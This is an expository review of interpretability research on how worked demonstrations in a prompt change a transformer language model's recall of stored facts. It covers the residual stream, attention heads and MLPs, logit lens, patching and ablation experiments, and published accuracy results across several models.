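# How in-context demonstrations change a language model's factual recall

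## Factual recall, demonstrations and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Some of what it picks up in training concerns the world: capitals, birthplaces, who owns which company. *Factual recall* is the production of such an answer from the model's weights, when the prompt does not contain it. *In-context learning* is the performance of a task that the prompt illustrates with worked examples, with no change to the weights. A model needs both to complete this line:

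Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →

The two finished pairs are *demonstrations* and Egypt is the *query*. The right continuation, Cairo, doesn't appear in the prompt and can't be inferred from the pairs. So the demonstrations can only change what the model does with a fact already in its weights.

Demonstrations can greatly improve a model's recall. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, took six simple tasks, including naming a country's capital, and kept only the queries that a model answered correctly after ten demonstrations. On a *zero-shot* prompt, one with no demonstrations, GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) got 5.5% of these queries right, and the much larger Llama 2 70B got 8.2%. Most of the six tasks are not factual (antonyms and plurals, for instance), so the figures are only a rough guide to factual recall. A bare "Egypt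 →" fails because a population figure or a comma would continue it just as well as the capital would.

A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when the request takes an unfamiliar form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), two models learned the same new facts in the same declarative wording, and both answered well in that wording, but only one had earlier training on other forms of request. On a list form that neither stage of training had used, accuracy was 0.977 with the earlier training and 0.000 without it. This experiment changed the models' weights, whereas demonstrations change only the prompt.

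In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) describe a fact as a *subject* (Egypt), a *relation* (capital of) and an *answer* (Cairo). The model must infer the relation from the demonstrated pairs and then retrieve the answer for the new subject. Both steps need stored knowledge, since "Japan → Tokyo" illustrates a relation only to a model that already links Japan with Tokyo. The demonstrations may also fit more than one relation. Tokyo and Santiago are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so "Japan → Tokyo" and "Chile → Santiago" fit either relation. This doesn't matter for Egypt, because Cairo is the answer either way, but for Turkey the model would have to choose between Ankara and Istanbul. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any two pairs fit at most one relation, which real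 prompts don't guarantee.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the *residual stream*, which Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares to a row of sliders: each direction in the vector space stands for some property, and each layer moves some of the sliders. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the vector at the last token after layer ℓ is

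hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where mₗ is the output of the layer's MLP and aₗⱼ is the output of its attention head number j. Nothing overwrites the old vector; every component adds to it. That is why researchers can ask what a single head contributed. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, which makes 448 heads to ask about.

An *attention head* copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, with the weights summing to one, and adds up what it takes from each:

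aₗⱼ = Wₗⱼ Σᵢ αₗⱼ(i) vₗⱼ(i)

Here αₗⱼ(i) is the weight on position i, vₗⱼ(i) is a projection of the vector at that position, and Wₗⱼ is a learned matrix that maps the sum back into the residual stream. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of a layer) processes one position at a time. Many researchers think MLPs store most of a model's factual knowledge. In Beckmann's idealised example, attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP combines the two into a direction for the person. That direction then triggers a stored association, "plays basketball".

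The *final position* is the last token of the prompt, here the arrow after "Egypt". The model predicts its answer from the vector at that position after the last layer. Only attention moves information between positions, so information from the demonstrations must reach the arrow through attention heads, either directly or by way of the token "Egypt". The indirect route is possible because "Egypt" comes after both demonstrations and can attend to them.

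### Reading, swapping and removing internal states

Most of the evidence about these parts comes from three techniques, and they support different conclusions.

The *logit lens* decodes the residual stream at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer, and lists the words that score highest. It can show that "Cairo" is readable at layer 20, for example, but not that later layers use it. The reading is also approximate, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) warn in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that it is least reliable in early layers.

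*Activation patching* replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run and measures the change in the answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues ran a model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise on the subject's tokens so that "Seattle" became unlikely, and then repeated the noisy run with a single clean vector restored. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried something the answer depends on. This is causal evidence, which the logit lens can't give, but it doesn't locate the weights that hold the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the layers where patching has the strongest effect are often not the best ones to edit when changing a fact. Experimenters also tend to restore several adjacent layers together (ten in the Space Needle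 example), so an effect that seems to come from one layer may come from the whole group.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. If the model then fails to give the answer, it needed that component in that run, but the failure doesn't show what the component was doing. A null result is harder to interpret, because other components may do the same job. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for minimal sets of layers that suffice to prepare a subject for recall. For about 80% of the facts they tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a second set that also worked. They leave open whether the models ever use the second set when nobody intervenes.

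### How recall works without demonstrations

Researchers have used these tools to develop an account of zero-shot recall that Popovič and Färber (2026) call the canonical picture in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. It describes prompts that state the relation in words, such as "Beats Music is owned by". The account has three steps: the model enriches its representation of the subject, information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention heads there extract the answer.

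The enrichment happens at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, over 1,000 factual statements, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one clean vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the same position. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the vector for "Iron Man" gave high scores to words such as Marvel, armor and Stark, and across subjects, close to half of the top 50 words in the upper layers were plausible attributes. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. So by the middle of the network, the vector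 at the position of "Egypt" probably contains a lot of information about Egypt, including its capital.

For the second step, Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to chosen words, over a window of several layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation cut the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation words had its effect at earlier layers than blocking the subject.

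Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested this order in four newer models. He took the final-position vector from a prompt about the language of Japan and put it into a prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers the output tended to become "French", so the patch had replaced the relation but not the subject. In late layers it became "Japanese", so the patch had replaced both. By his measure, the relation controlled the output from the final position 10 to 16 layers before the subject did, a gap of 31–44% of the network's depth. In early layers, the subject's information was still at the subject's own token. Patching there changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while patching at the final position changed it in about 2%. I would put more weight on the order than on the layer numbers, since the prompts were short fill-in-the-blank templates.

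The third step is extraction. Geva and colleagues decoded what the attention heads add to the final position at the layers where the subject's information arrives. For 68.2% of queries in GPT-2, the top word in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than pass along a finished answer. MLPs at the final position also produced the eventual answer as their top word for 31.3% of queries, so extraction usually happens through attention, but not always.

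Later work has complicated each step. Hochman and colleagues found that enrichment takes several layers, often with gaps between them, so the fact is not looked up in any single layer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the patching tests on 17 models. They found the early MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but a dominant role for early attention in models based on Qwen. In the Qwen family, restoring early attention had a large effect, but holding it in its corrupted state had little. They attributed the difference to a weakness of the second test, and zeroing the outputs supported the role of attention.

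In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) question whether a model recalls a fact through a single extraction step. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found some heads that promote things associated with the Colosseum (Rome, Italy) and others that promote countries in general (Italy, Spain), whatever the subject. Italy gets the highest score because both groups promote it. On this view, the relation can raise the scores of a class of answers without operating on the subject's vector.

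### What a demonstration could supply

The prompt "Egypt →" has no words that express the relation, so the second step has no relation to carry. A demonstration therefore most obviously contributes the relation. If "Japan → Tokyo" leads the model to represent something equivalent to "capital of", and attention heads carry that to the final arrow, the rest of recall can proceed as in an ordinary sentence. Todd and colleagues extracted a candidate for this signal, which they call a function vector.

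A demonstration also shows *the expected form of the answer*, which here is a city name of one or two words directly after the arrow. This would act at the end of recall by raising the probability of every city, whatever the subject. With only this information about form and an enriched vector for Egypt, a model will probably output Cairo, even if it hasn't represented "capital of" in any strict sense. The additive account of Chughtai and colleagues makes form and relation even harder to separate.

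Finally, the demonstrations contain *text to copy*. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In this prompt, the final arrow matches the two earlier arrows, so an induction head would copy Tokyo or Santiago. Copying bypasses all three steps of recall. It helps when the answer is in the prompt, but here it can only produce a wrong answer.

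One way to separate these contributions is a *shuffled-label prompt*, such as "Japan → Santiago, Chile → Tokyo, Egypt →", which keeps the form and the copyable text but pairs the inputs with the wrong outputs. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that random labels lowered the performance of 12 models by only 0–5 percentage points, while random English words in place of the labels lowered it by 5–16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The tasks were classification and multiple choice, where the model picks from a few options and mostly needs a list of them. Factual recall has no such list, so form may not matter as much there as these results suggest.

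The pairing mattered much more on Todd and colleagues' six tasks. They selected only queries that GPT-J answered correctly after correct demonstrations. GPT-J answered 39.1% of these correctly after shuffled demonstrations and 5.5% with none. For factual tasks, even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relation. A shuffled list of countries and capitals still strongly suggests that the answer should be a capital, so GPT-J may have answered some of the 39.1% by inferring the relation despite the shuffling.

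Demonstrations could also act on the first step, the enrichment of the subject, although none of the three contributions belongs to it. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines prompts in which a stated year determines the right answer. In four open models, the year altered the vector at the subject's last token and also reached the final position directly, where MLPs turned it into a preference for the answer that fits the year. The effects of these two routes added up, and both operated in most queries. The finding applies to demonstrations only by analogy, but "Japan → Tokyo" could act by the same two routes. It could make the capital more prominent in the vector for Egypt, or it could bring the relation to the arrow without changing Egypt's vector.

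## How demonstrations change the answers a model gives

The most direct way to study demonstrations is to change the prompt and score the answers. Many of these experiments ask full questions, such as "What city and state was Dan Wickline born in?", which already state the relation. Others use bare pairs like "Japan → Tokyo", so the model has to infer the relation from the demonstrations. The results differ a good deal between the two formats.

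### Full questions and bare pairs

In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked 31 models 2,000 full questions without giving them any text to consult. The demonstrations were other questions and answers chosen at random, so most of them concerned a different relation from the query. Under *exact match*, an output was correct only if it consisted of the answer alone. Under *contains*, it was correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with zero, one and ten demonstrations.

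| Model | Exact match, 0 | Exact match, 1 | Exact match, 10 | Contains, 0 | Contains, 1 | Contains, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 3.45 | 28.85 | 30.45 | 30.35 | 29.85 | 31.55 |
| LLaMA-7B | 14.65 | 33.25 | 35.05 | 35.20 | 34.15 | 36.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.45 | 38.90 | 40.75 | 29.25 | 39.80 | 42.60 |
| LLaMA-65B | 35.25 | 47.15 | 52.45 | 49.20 | 48.45 | 54.10 |
| GPT-4 | 58.60 | 59.85 | 65.90 | 64.65 | 63.20 | 69.15 |

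A single demonstration more than doubled LLaMA-7B's exact-match score, but its contains score fell by a point. Without a demonstration, the model often gave the right answer inside a longer output, and the demonstration mainly made its answers shorter. MPT-7B shows the same pattern more strongly. But Mistral-7B's contains score also rose by more than ten points, so brevity can't explain its gain. Going from one demonstration to ten added five to six points for LLaMA-65B and GPT-4 on either score. When the researchers tried every number from zero to ten on the LLaMA models, the gains levelled off after three to five.

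These models date from 2023, and the effects may differ in size for newer ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, gained only about one point of exact match from the first demonstration. Current models have had similar training and probably need little help with format either.

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tested bare pairs, which are closer to the "Egypt →" prompt. They gave models 50 pairs separated only by spaces, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". Across 12 relations and four open models, this produced the right answer for 61% of facts, compared with 45% for hand-written sentence prompts and 32% for machine-mined ones. To remove the effect of format, they also checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than 99 other possible answers for the same relation. On this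 multiple-choice score, the bare pairs reached 78% and the hand-written prompts 71%, so the advantage shrank from 16 points to 7. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, they also inserted words expressing the relation between each subject and its answer. This helped little or not at all, so the pairs seem to have conveyed the relation about as well as the words did.

A single pair may not be enough to show which relation is meant. After "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", Llama 2 7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. After four pairs of laureates and birth years, it gave 1939, the year he was born. A name and a year fit several relations, and with one pair the model seems to have recalled a true fact under the wrong one. On the birth years of Nobel laureates, the more accurate models needed fewer pairs to reach 95% of their 50-pair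 score.

### Which parts of a demonstration matter

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, compared demonstrations of the query's own relation with demonstrations of random relations. Their prompts were sentences with a blank, such as "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", which the model had to fill with one word. Llama 3 8B was right 52% of the time with four demonstrations from random relations, and 69% of the time with four from the same relation in varied wordings.

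The format was the same in both conditions and the query already stated its relation in words, so something else must explain the 17-point gap. Demonstrations of the same relation also show what type of answer is expected and how specific it should be, for example a country instead of a continent. For relations with few possible answers, they may narrow the choice to a short list. They may also make the stated relation easier for the model to use. The wording of the demonstrations seems to matter less. The model gave the same answer to two versions of a question 22% of the time when the demonstrations used random relations, 37% when they used the query's relation, and 40% when they also shared the query's wording.

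Demonstrations with wrong answers can make large models recall facts less accurately, although the random-label result of Min and colleagues suggested that wrong answers hardly matter in classification and multiple choice. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on facts, giving each demonstrated question a random answer of the right type, such as the United States Marine Corps instead of the Royal Navy for Henry Curtis's military branch. With ten such demonstrations, exact match fell from 52.45% to 29.45% for LLaMA-65B and from 53.45% to 37.05% for Falcon-180B, while smaller models hardly changed.

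So the random-label result doesn't extend to factual recall in large models. The false pairs themselves must have harmed recall, because the model wasn't missing information about the task: the query still stated the relation, and the false answers still had the right type and format. This matters for any shuffled-label prompt, because shuffling the answers to remove the relation also adds false statements.

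The harm depended largely on whether the model could already answer the demonstrated questions correctly. Yuan and colleagues called such questions *known* and the others *unknown*. LLaMA-65B scored 26.60% after ten known questions with false answers, but 42.90% after ten unknown ones. LLaMA-13B showed no such difference with fewer demonstrations, but with 32 its score fell to 24.45% for known questions and stayed at 40.80% for unknown ones.

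Wu and colleagues found something similar with bare pairs of names and birth years. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates and recorded the probability of each correct year given everything before it. This probability rose along the list and settled at about 0.85. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people and years barely affected the probabilities for the real laureates nearby, but pairing 40 real laureates with false years lowered those probabilities sharply.

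However, a list with 160 genuine pairs still shows the relation clearly. Llama 2 7B failed when every pair was unfamiliar. After four placeholder authors with years, it gave 2022 for Grünberg. This single example fits the earlier point that a model must have learned the pairs to identify the relation in them.

If familiarity helps a model to infer the relation, correct demonstrations should work better when the model knows them. For full questions, the evidence for this is weak. Yuan and colleagues found similar accuracy with known and unknown demonstrations as long as the answers were correct. *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (Lee, Atreya and colleagues, 2023) tested questions with several right answers. On one dataset, Llama 2 13B scored 18.3 with known demonstrations and 17.2 with unknown ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and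 missing answers. On another, it scored 9.8 with known demonstrations and 10.9 with unknown ones. Demonstrations that the model could partly answer gave the highest scores on both datasets, 18.5 and 11.3, but the differences are small.

In a second, better-controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the demonstrated questions fixed and changed only which of the correct answers they showed, such as a famous US president or an obscure one. Scores tended to rise on all three datasets when they showed answers that the model assigned a higher probability. So familiarity probably does help, but the choice of questions can easily hide the effect.

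Correct demonstrations can even lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, on tasks that don't involve factual recall. For sentiment classification, they rewrote some of the 32 demonstrations as negations ("I can't say this film is wonderful") and corrected the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the zero-shot level, even though the prompts always included an instruction stating the task. Similarly, correct country-capital pairs such as "Japan → Tokyo" could lead a model to answer Istanbul for Turkey, because they also fit the relation "largest city".

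### Facts that a model stores but fails to produce

How much demonstrations could help with recall depends on how many facts a model has stored but can't produce when asked.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored, or *encoded*, a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and let it continue. In a second version, a question about the fact replaced the last sentence of the passage. The model responded eight times to each version with reasoning switched off, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either version were right. The test for *knowing* a fact left out the passage and used four questions, two that asked for the answer given the subject and two that asked for the subject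 given the answer. The model had to pass the same threshold on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. The researchers attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall, and a larger share for stronger models. Smaller models more often lack the fact. Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and could recall 63.3% of those. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and could recall 84.6% of those.

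The test for knowing a fact is stricter than the test for encoding it, which inflates the gap between them. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly, including the reversed ones. Even so, GPT-5 passed the direct questions for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so the difference in strictness doesn't explain the whole gap. A long passage may also let a model guess an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but their filter probably missed some.

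The results suggest that surrounding text can help a model produce a fact that it can't produce from a question alone, although the text here was a Wikipedia passage, not a demonstration. Rewording the question made no significant difference, but *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* showed that wording can matter much more when a model has had no training on similar requests.

A prompt can also improve a model's access to stored facts without any demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) instructed models to go through related entities and facts before answering. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 43.0% to 56.9% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure entities. The added facts may have helped, but the model also used more computation because it wrote more text before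 answering.

### Related facts in the prompt

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They first had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer factual questions with reasoning switched on. They then used a language model to extract the factual statements from that reasoning and remove any that repeated the question or gave away its answer. Next, they asked each question again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in the prompt. For comparison, they replaced the facts with a meaningless sentence, repeated until it was as long as the facts.

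On two sets of 1,000 questions, the model was considerably more likely to get at least one of several sampled answers right with the facts in the prompt than with the dummy text. For example, when asked only for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered Jitari Malla. It named the seventh king when the prompt also contained dummy text, and correctly named Birendra when the prompt contained facts about the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect *factual priming*.

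The researchers' filter kept statements that mention the answer in another context, so the model could sometimes have copied the right name from the prompt. When they removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still clearly helped more than the dummy text, so copying can't explain the whole effect. The facts came from the model's own attempt at the same question, though, so they were probably more useful than facts an experimenter might choose.

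Dummy text also affected accuracy. In a related test with reasoning on, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy was higher than with reasoning off, at 26.2% versus 20.6% on one set and 55.4% versus 45.7% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so part of the gain came from the added length.

This explanation fits few-shot prompts less well, although they are also longer than zero-shot ones. The repeated sentence came after the question, so the model could keep processing the question at those positions. Demonstrations come before the query, so what the model computes at "Japan → Tokyo" can't depend on Egypt.

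The factual priming experiment makes it plausible that demonstrations ease access to a stored fact, but it doesn't test demonstrations. In the reasoning-off test, the related facts came after the question, whereas demonstrations come before it. Those facts also concerned the same narrow topic as the question. The other kings of Nepal are much more closely related to Birendra than Japan and Tokyo are to Cairo.

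### What a higher score can mean

Demonstrations may raise accuracy by clarifying the relation, clarifying the format, or making the fact easier to retrieve. The scoring methods only partly separate these effects. The contains score doesn't penalize long answers, but a long answer is more likely to include the right words. The score may therefore overstate recall for zero-shot prompts and understate how much the first demonstration improves it.

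Multiple-choice scores have a different weakness. The model doesn't have to produce the right format, but it also chooses only from the listed answers, so it may pick the right one even if it can barely recall the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models almost never generated the right author for some books or the right founder for some companies, but still preferred the right name to a random one. This evidence is thin, since the lowest accuracy the paper claims for that preference is 50%, the same as guessing. If the preference is real, though, the drop from 16 points to 7 in Wu and colleagues' comparison could reflect how easily the model recalls the facts as well as whether it uses the right format.

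The 17-point gap in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Four demonstrations of the right relation may have shown Llama 3 what type of answer to give, or they may have helped it recall facts that it would otherwise have missed. With a bare prompt such as "Egypt →", the first few pairs can change which relation the model infers, how it formats its answer and how easily it recalls the fact, all at once. Accuracy alone can't show how much each change contributes.

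## What the intermediate states show during recall

Researchers track recall by decoding the residual stream at the final position after each layer and measuring how much each component adds to the answer's score. In prompts about capitals, the country's name usually becomes readable a few layers before the capital. But most of these prompts state the relation in words, so they give only indirect evidence about bare pairs such as "Egypt →".

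### Reading a vector as words

At the end of the network, a transformer rescales the vector at the final position and compares it with a stored direction for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a *logit*, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer:

sₗ(t) = uₜ · Norm(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Norm is the rescaling that normally follows the last layer, and uₜ is the direction for token t. In the running example, a researcher would calculate this after each layer, at the last arrow, to see how highly "Egypt" and "Cairo" score.

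*Direct logit attribution* does this for a single component. The final vector is a sum of everything the components added, so the final score is approximately a sum as well. The share that comes from head j in layer ℓ is

dₗⱼ(t) = uₜ · aₗⱼ / σ

where aₗⱼ is the head's output and σ is the factor by which the final rescaling shrank the vector in that run. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, which let Chughtai and colleagues divide each head's share further, by source token. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of "Cairo". The division might show that 2 of them came from the token "Egypt" and 1 from "Tokyo" (the numbers are invented).

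The method measures only a component's direct effect on the output. A head could be essential to the answer without directly adding to the score of "Cairo", for example by carrying the relation to the final arrow, where a later MLP uses it.

### The country appears before the capital

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) applies the logit lens to prompts with one demonstration, such as a question about the capital of France with its answer, Paris, followed by the same question about Poland. It tests six models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). The table gives the top word at the final position in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. For the right-hand column, the prompt also contained the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw."

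| Layer | Answer not in the prompt | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16–18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19–23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

Merullo and colleagues compare the left-hand sequence to computing a function, get_capital(Poland) = Warsaw. They call the stage at which the country is readable *argument formation* and the switch to the capital *function application*. On prompts they answered correctly, most models made this switch, and did so at a similar relative depth, about two thirds of the way through, despite their different sizes.

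At the last arrow in the running example, the lens would show nothing meaningful in the early layers, "Egypt" in the middle layers and "Cairo" in the later layers. This is an extrapolation, because the tested prompts contain the word "capital".

### A vector that turns countries into capitals

The switch usually happened when an MLP added its output to the residual stream. In the Poland example, this was the MLP in layer 19. Merullo and colleagues saved its output vector and tested whether it would cause the same switch for other countries in unrelated text.

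The test prompts repeated a meaningless sequence: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The pattern leads the model to predict "China", and nothing in it concerns capitals. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18–23 with the saved vector. The typical rank of the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd for countries and from about 17th to 4th for US states. The correct capital became the top word for 21.3% of countries, and the vector had no real effect for about 37%. Sometimes the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

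The six replaced MLPs now gave the same output for every country, so they can't have looked up Beijing, and one fixed vector can't contain every country's capital. The link between China and Beijing must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as earlier layers, the attention heads that were still running, or the way the model arranges its word directions. The paper's title refers to this last possibility. In word2vec, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector, the step from Poland to Warsaw is roughly the same as the step from China to Beijing.

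If the model already links Egypt with Cairo, a demonstration such as "Japan → Tokyo" might only need to trigger a general shift from countries towards capitals.

The evidence for such a general push is limited, however. The transfer test worked well in GPT-2 Medium, where Merullo and colleagues had picked the vectors and layers by hand, but the effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J. In tests on six other tasks, they found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, in which each input has its own output. Many facts aren't one-to-one. Several countries share an official language, for example, so a model may recall the language of Egypt in some other way.

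### Removing the MLPs

When the prompt contained the answer, GPT-2 Medium skipped the "Poland" stage, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the later MLPs to matter less for such prompts. They removed MLPs, starting with the last layers and working down, and compared how much accuracy fell with and without the answer in the prompt.

The most closely matched comparison used a task about coloured objects. A prompt might list a silver keychain and a brown sheet of paper, and the demonstration gave the colour of the first as either "silver" or "Silver". After "silver", the model could copy "brown" from the prompt, but after "Silver" it had to produce "Brown", which wasn't in the prompt. Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM reduced accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the answer, and by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalise the answer. The two prompts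 differed by a single character, so general damage to the model can't explain the gap.

All six models showed the same trend on country-capital prompts, but that comparison is less fair because a capital is much easier to give when it appears in the prompt.

The coloured-objects task is also the closest this paper comes to testing bare pairs. The prompt contains no instruction to capitalise the answer, so the model can learn this requirement only from the demonstration. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on the capital-letter version was 41% with all MLPs in place, 4.5% with those in the top third of the network removed, and 29.5% when a single saved capitalising vector replaced them. So a demonstration alone can determine which transformation the late layers need to apply. But capitalising a word isn't recalling a fact, and this paper doesn't show that "Japan → Tokyo" triggers the country-to-capital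 vector in the same way.

### The heads that move the country

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, asked how the country's name reaches the final position. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They combined 15 countries with 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of Egypt is", and gave no demonstrations at first. Using the logit lens, they found that the country stood out at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

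To find the heads responsible, each head's output was replaced with its average over prompts about various countries, which removes the information about the particular country. The capital's score fell most when this was done to two heads, L9H8 (layer 9, head 8) and L10H0. Both attended mainly to the country's name. The more they attended to it, the more their output pointed in the direction of that name, with a correlation of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. We would expect this if the heads copy the country's name, such as "Egypt", to the final position.

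When Lv and colleagues applied the weights of attention head L9H8 to a country's vector, correct capitals appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens, so the head did more than copy. Function application therefore begins inside an attention head, before the MLP that completes it. L10H0 was also active on a second task, naming a product's developer, but L9H8 was not.

The MLP in layer 10 completed the switch from country to capital. The capital was behind the country before the model added this MLP's output to the residual stream, and ahead afterwards. The logit lens couldn't show how this happened, because decoding the output alone gave both words a probability of about zero. The output was almost at right angles to both words' directions, but Lv and colleagues argue that a small component of it moved the stream away from the country and towards the capital. A small change in the difference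 between two close scores can reverse their order.

The researchers tested this by splitting the MLP's output into a weighted sum of the head outputs and a remainder. Within the plane defined by the two words' directions, the remainder pointed close to the direction from country to capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match). A random direction in the plane would come this close about one time in ten, so the result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Similar results in GPT-2 Medium and Large (0.661 and 0.821) add some support, although the researchers chose the layer in those models partly by looking for the best alignment.

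### Adding demonstrations to a clear request

Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with one or two country-capital demonstrations before the same prompts. The influential heads stayed mostly the same, and the country still appeared before the capital. The model still seems to use the zero-shot mechanism in this setting, but the demonstrations changed it in three ways.

- Both words became readable one layer earlier, at layer 8. A further head that moves the country's name, L8H11, became more influential.
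- Another head, L8H6, attended strongly from the final position to the demonstrated capitals. Lv and colleagues suggest that this tells the model to expect the name of a capital, but they leave open how.
- The capital lost less probability in the last layer. With no demonstrations, both the country and the capital dropped sharply there, and GPT-2 small tended to continue with safe words such as "not".

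In the zero-shot prompts, "Cairo" could be the top prediction at layer 10 but rank below an uninformative word in the final output. Some attention heads in the last layer contributed to this by attending to the first token of the prompt and adding common words such as "and". Blocking these heads from attending to earlier positions raised the capital's probability after that layer's attention step from 13.41% to 31.68%. The model had therefore already retrieved the capital and then partly suppressed it, so a demonstration can help at this late stage without making the fact easier to find.

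Changing the wording had a related effect. At layer 9, the country's probability was up to 50% after "the capital of Egypt is" but only about 5% after "Egypt's capital is", where "located" was the most common top word. Demonstrations removed this difference. The relation was explicit in both wordings, so the demonstrations must have supplied something else, most likely the kind of answer to give.

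These findings come from tests on very well-known capitals, and mainly from one small model from 2019. Lv and colleagues found broadly similar mechanisms in models up to Llama 2 7B, but a model that already rarely answers "not" would gain less from the last effect.

### Partial evidence that adds up

Chughtai and colleagues describe a less orderly process than the sequence that argument passing and function application suggest, in which one component retrieves Egypt and the next converts it to Cairo. They used direct logit attribution on Pythia-2.8b, with zero-shot prompts that name the relation, and sorted attention heads by the source of each head's contribution to the correct answer.

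*Subject heads* draw on the subject's tokens at least ten times as much as on the relation's tokens. They extract facts about the subject regardless of which relation is in the prompt. For example, one subject head raised the score of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

*Relation heads* show the opposite ratio. After "has the capital city", they raise the scores of many capitals by similar amounts, whatever the country. Patching the strongest relation heads to remove information about the subject didn't lower performance on average, which confirms that these heads don't depend on the subject.

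*Mixed heads* use information from both the subject and the relation words. They use the subject to favour the correct answer and the relation words to raise the scores of the whole class of answers. The relation words often help them favour the correct answer too, because information about the subject has already spread to those later tokens.

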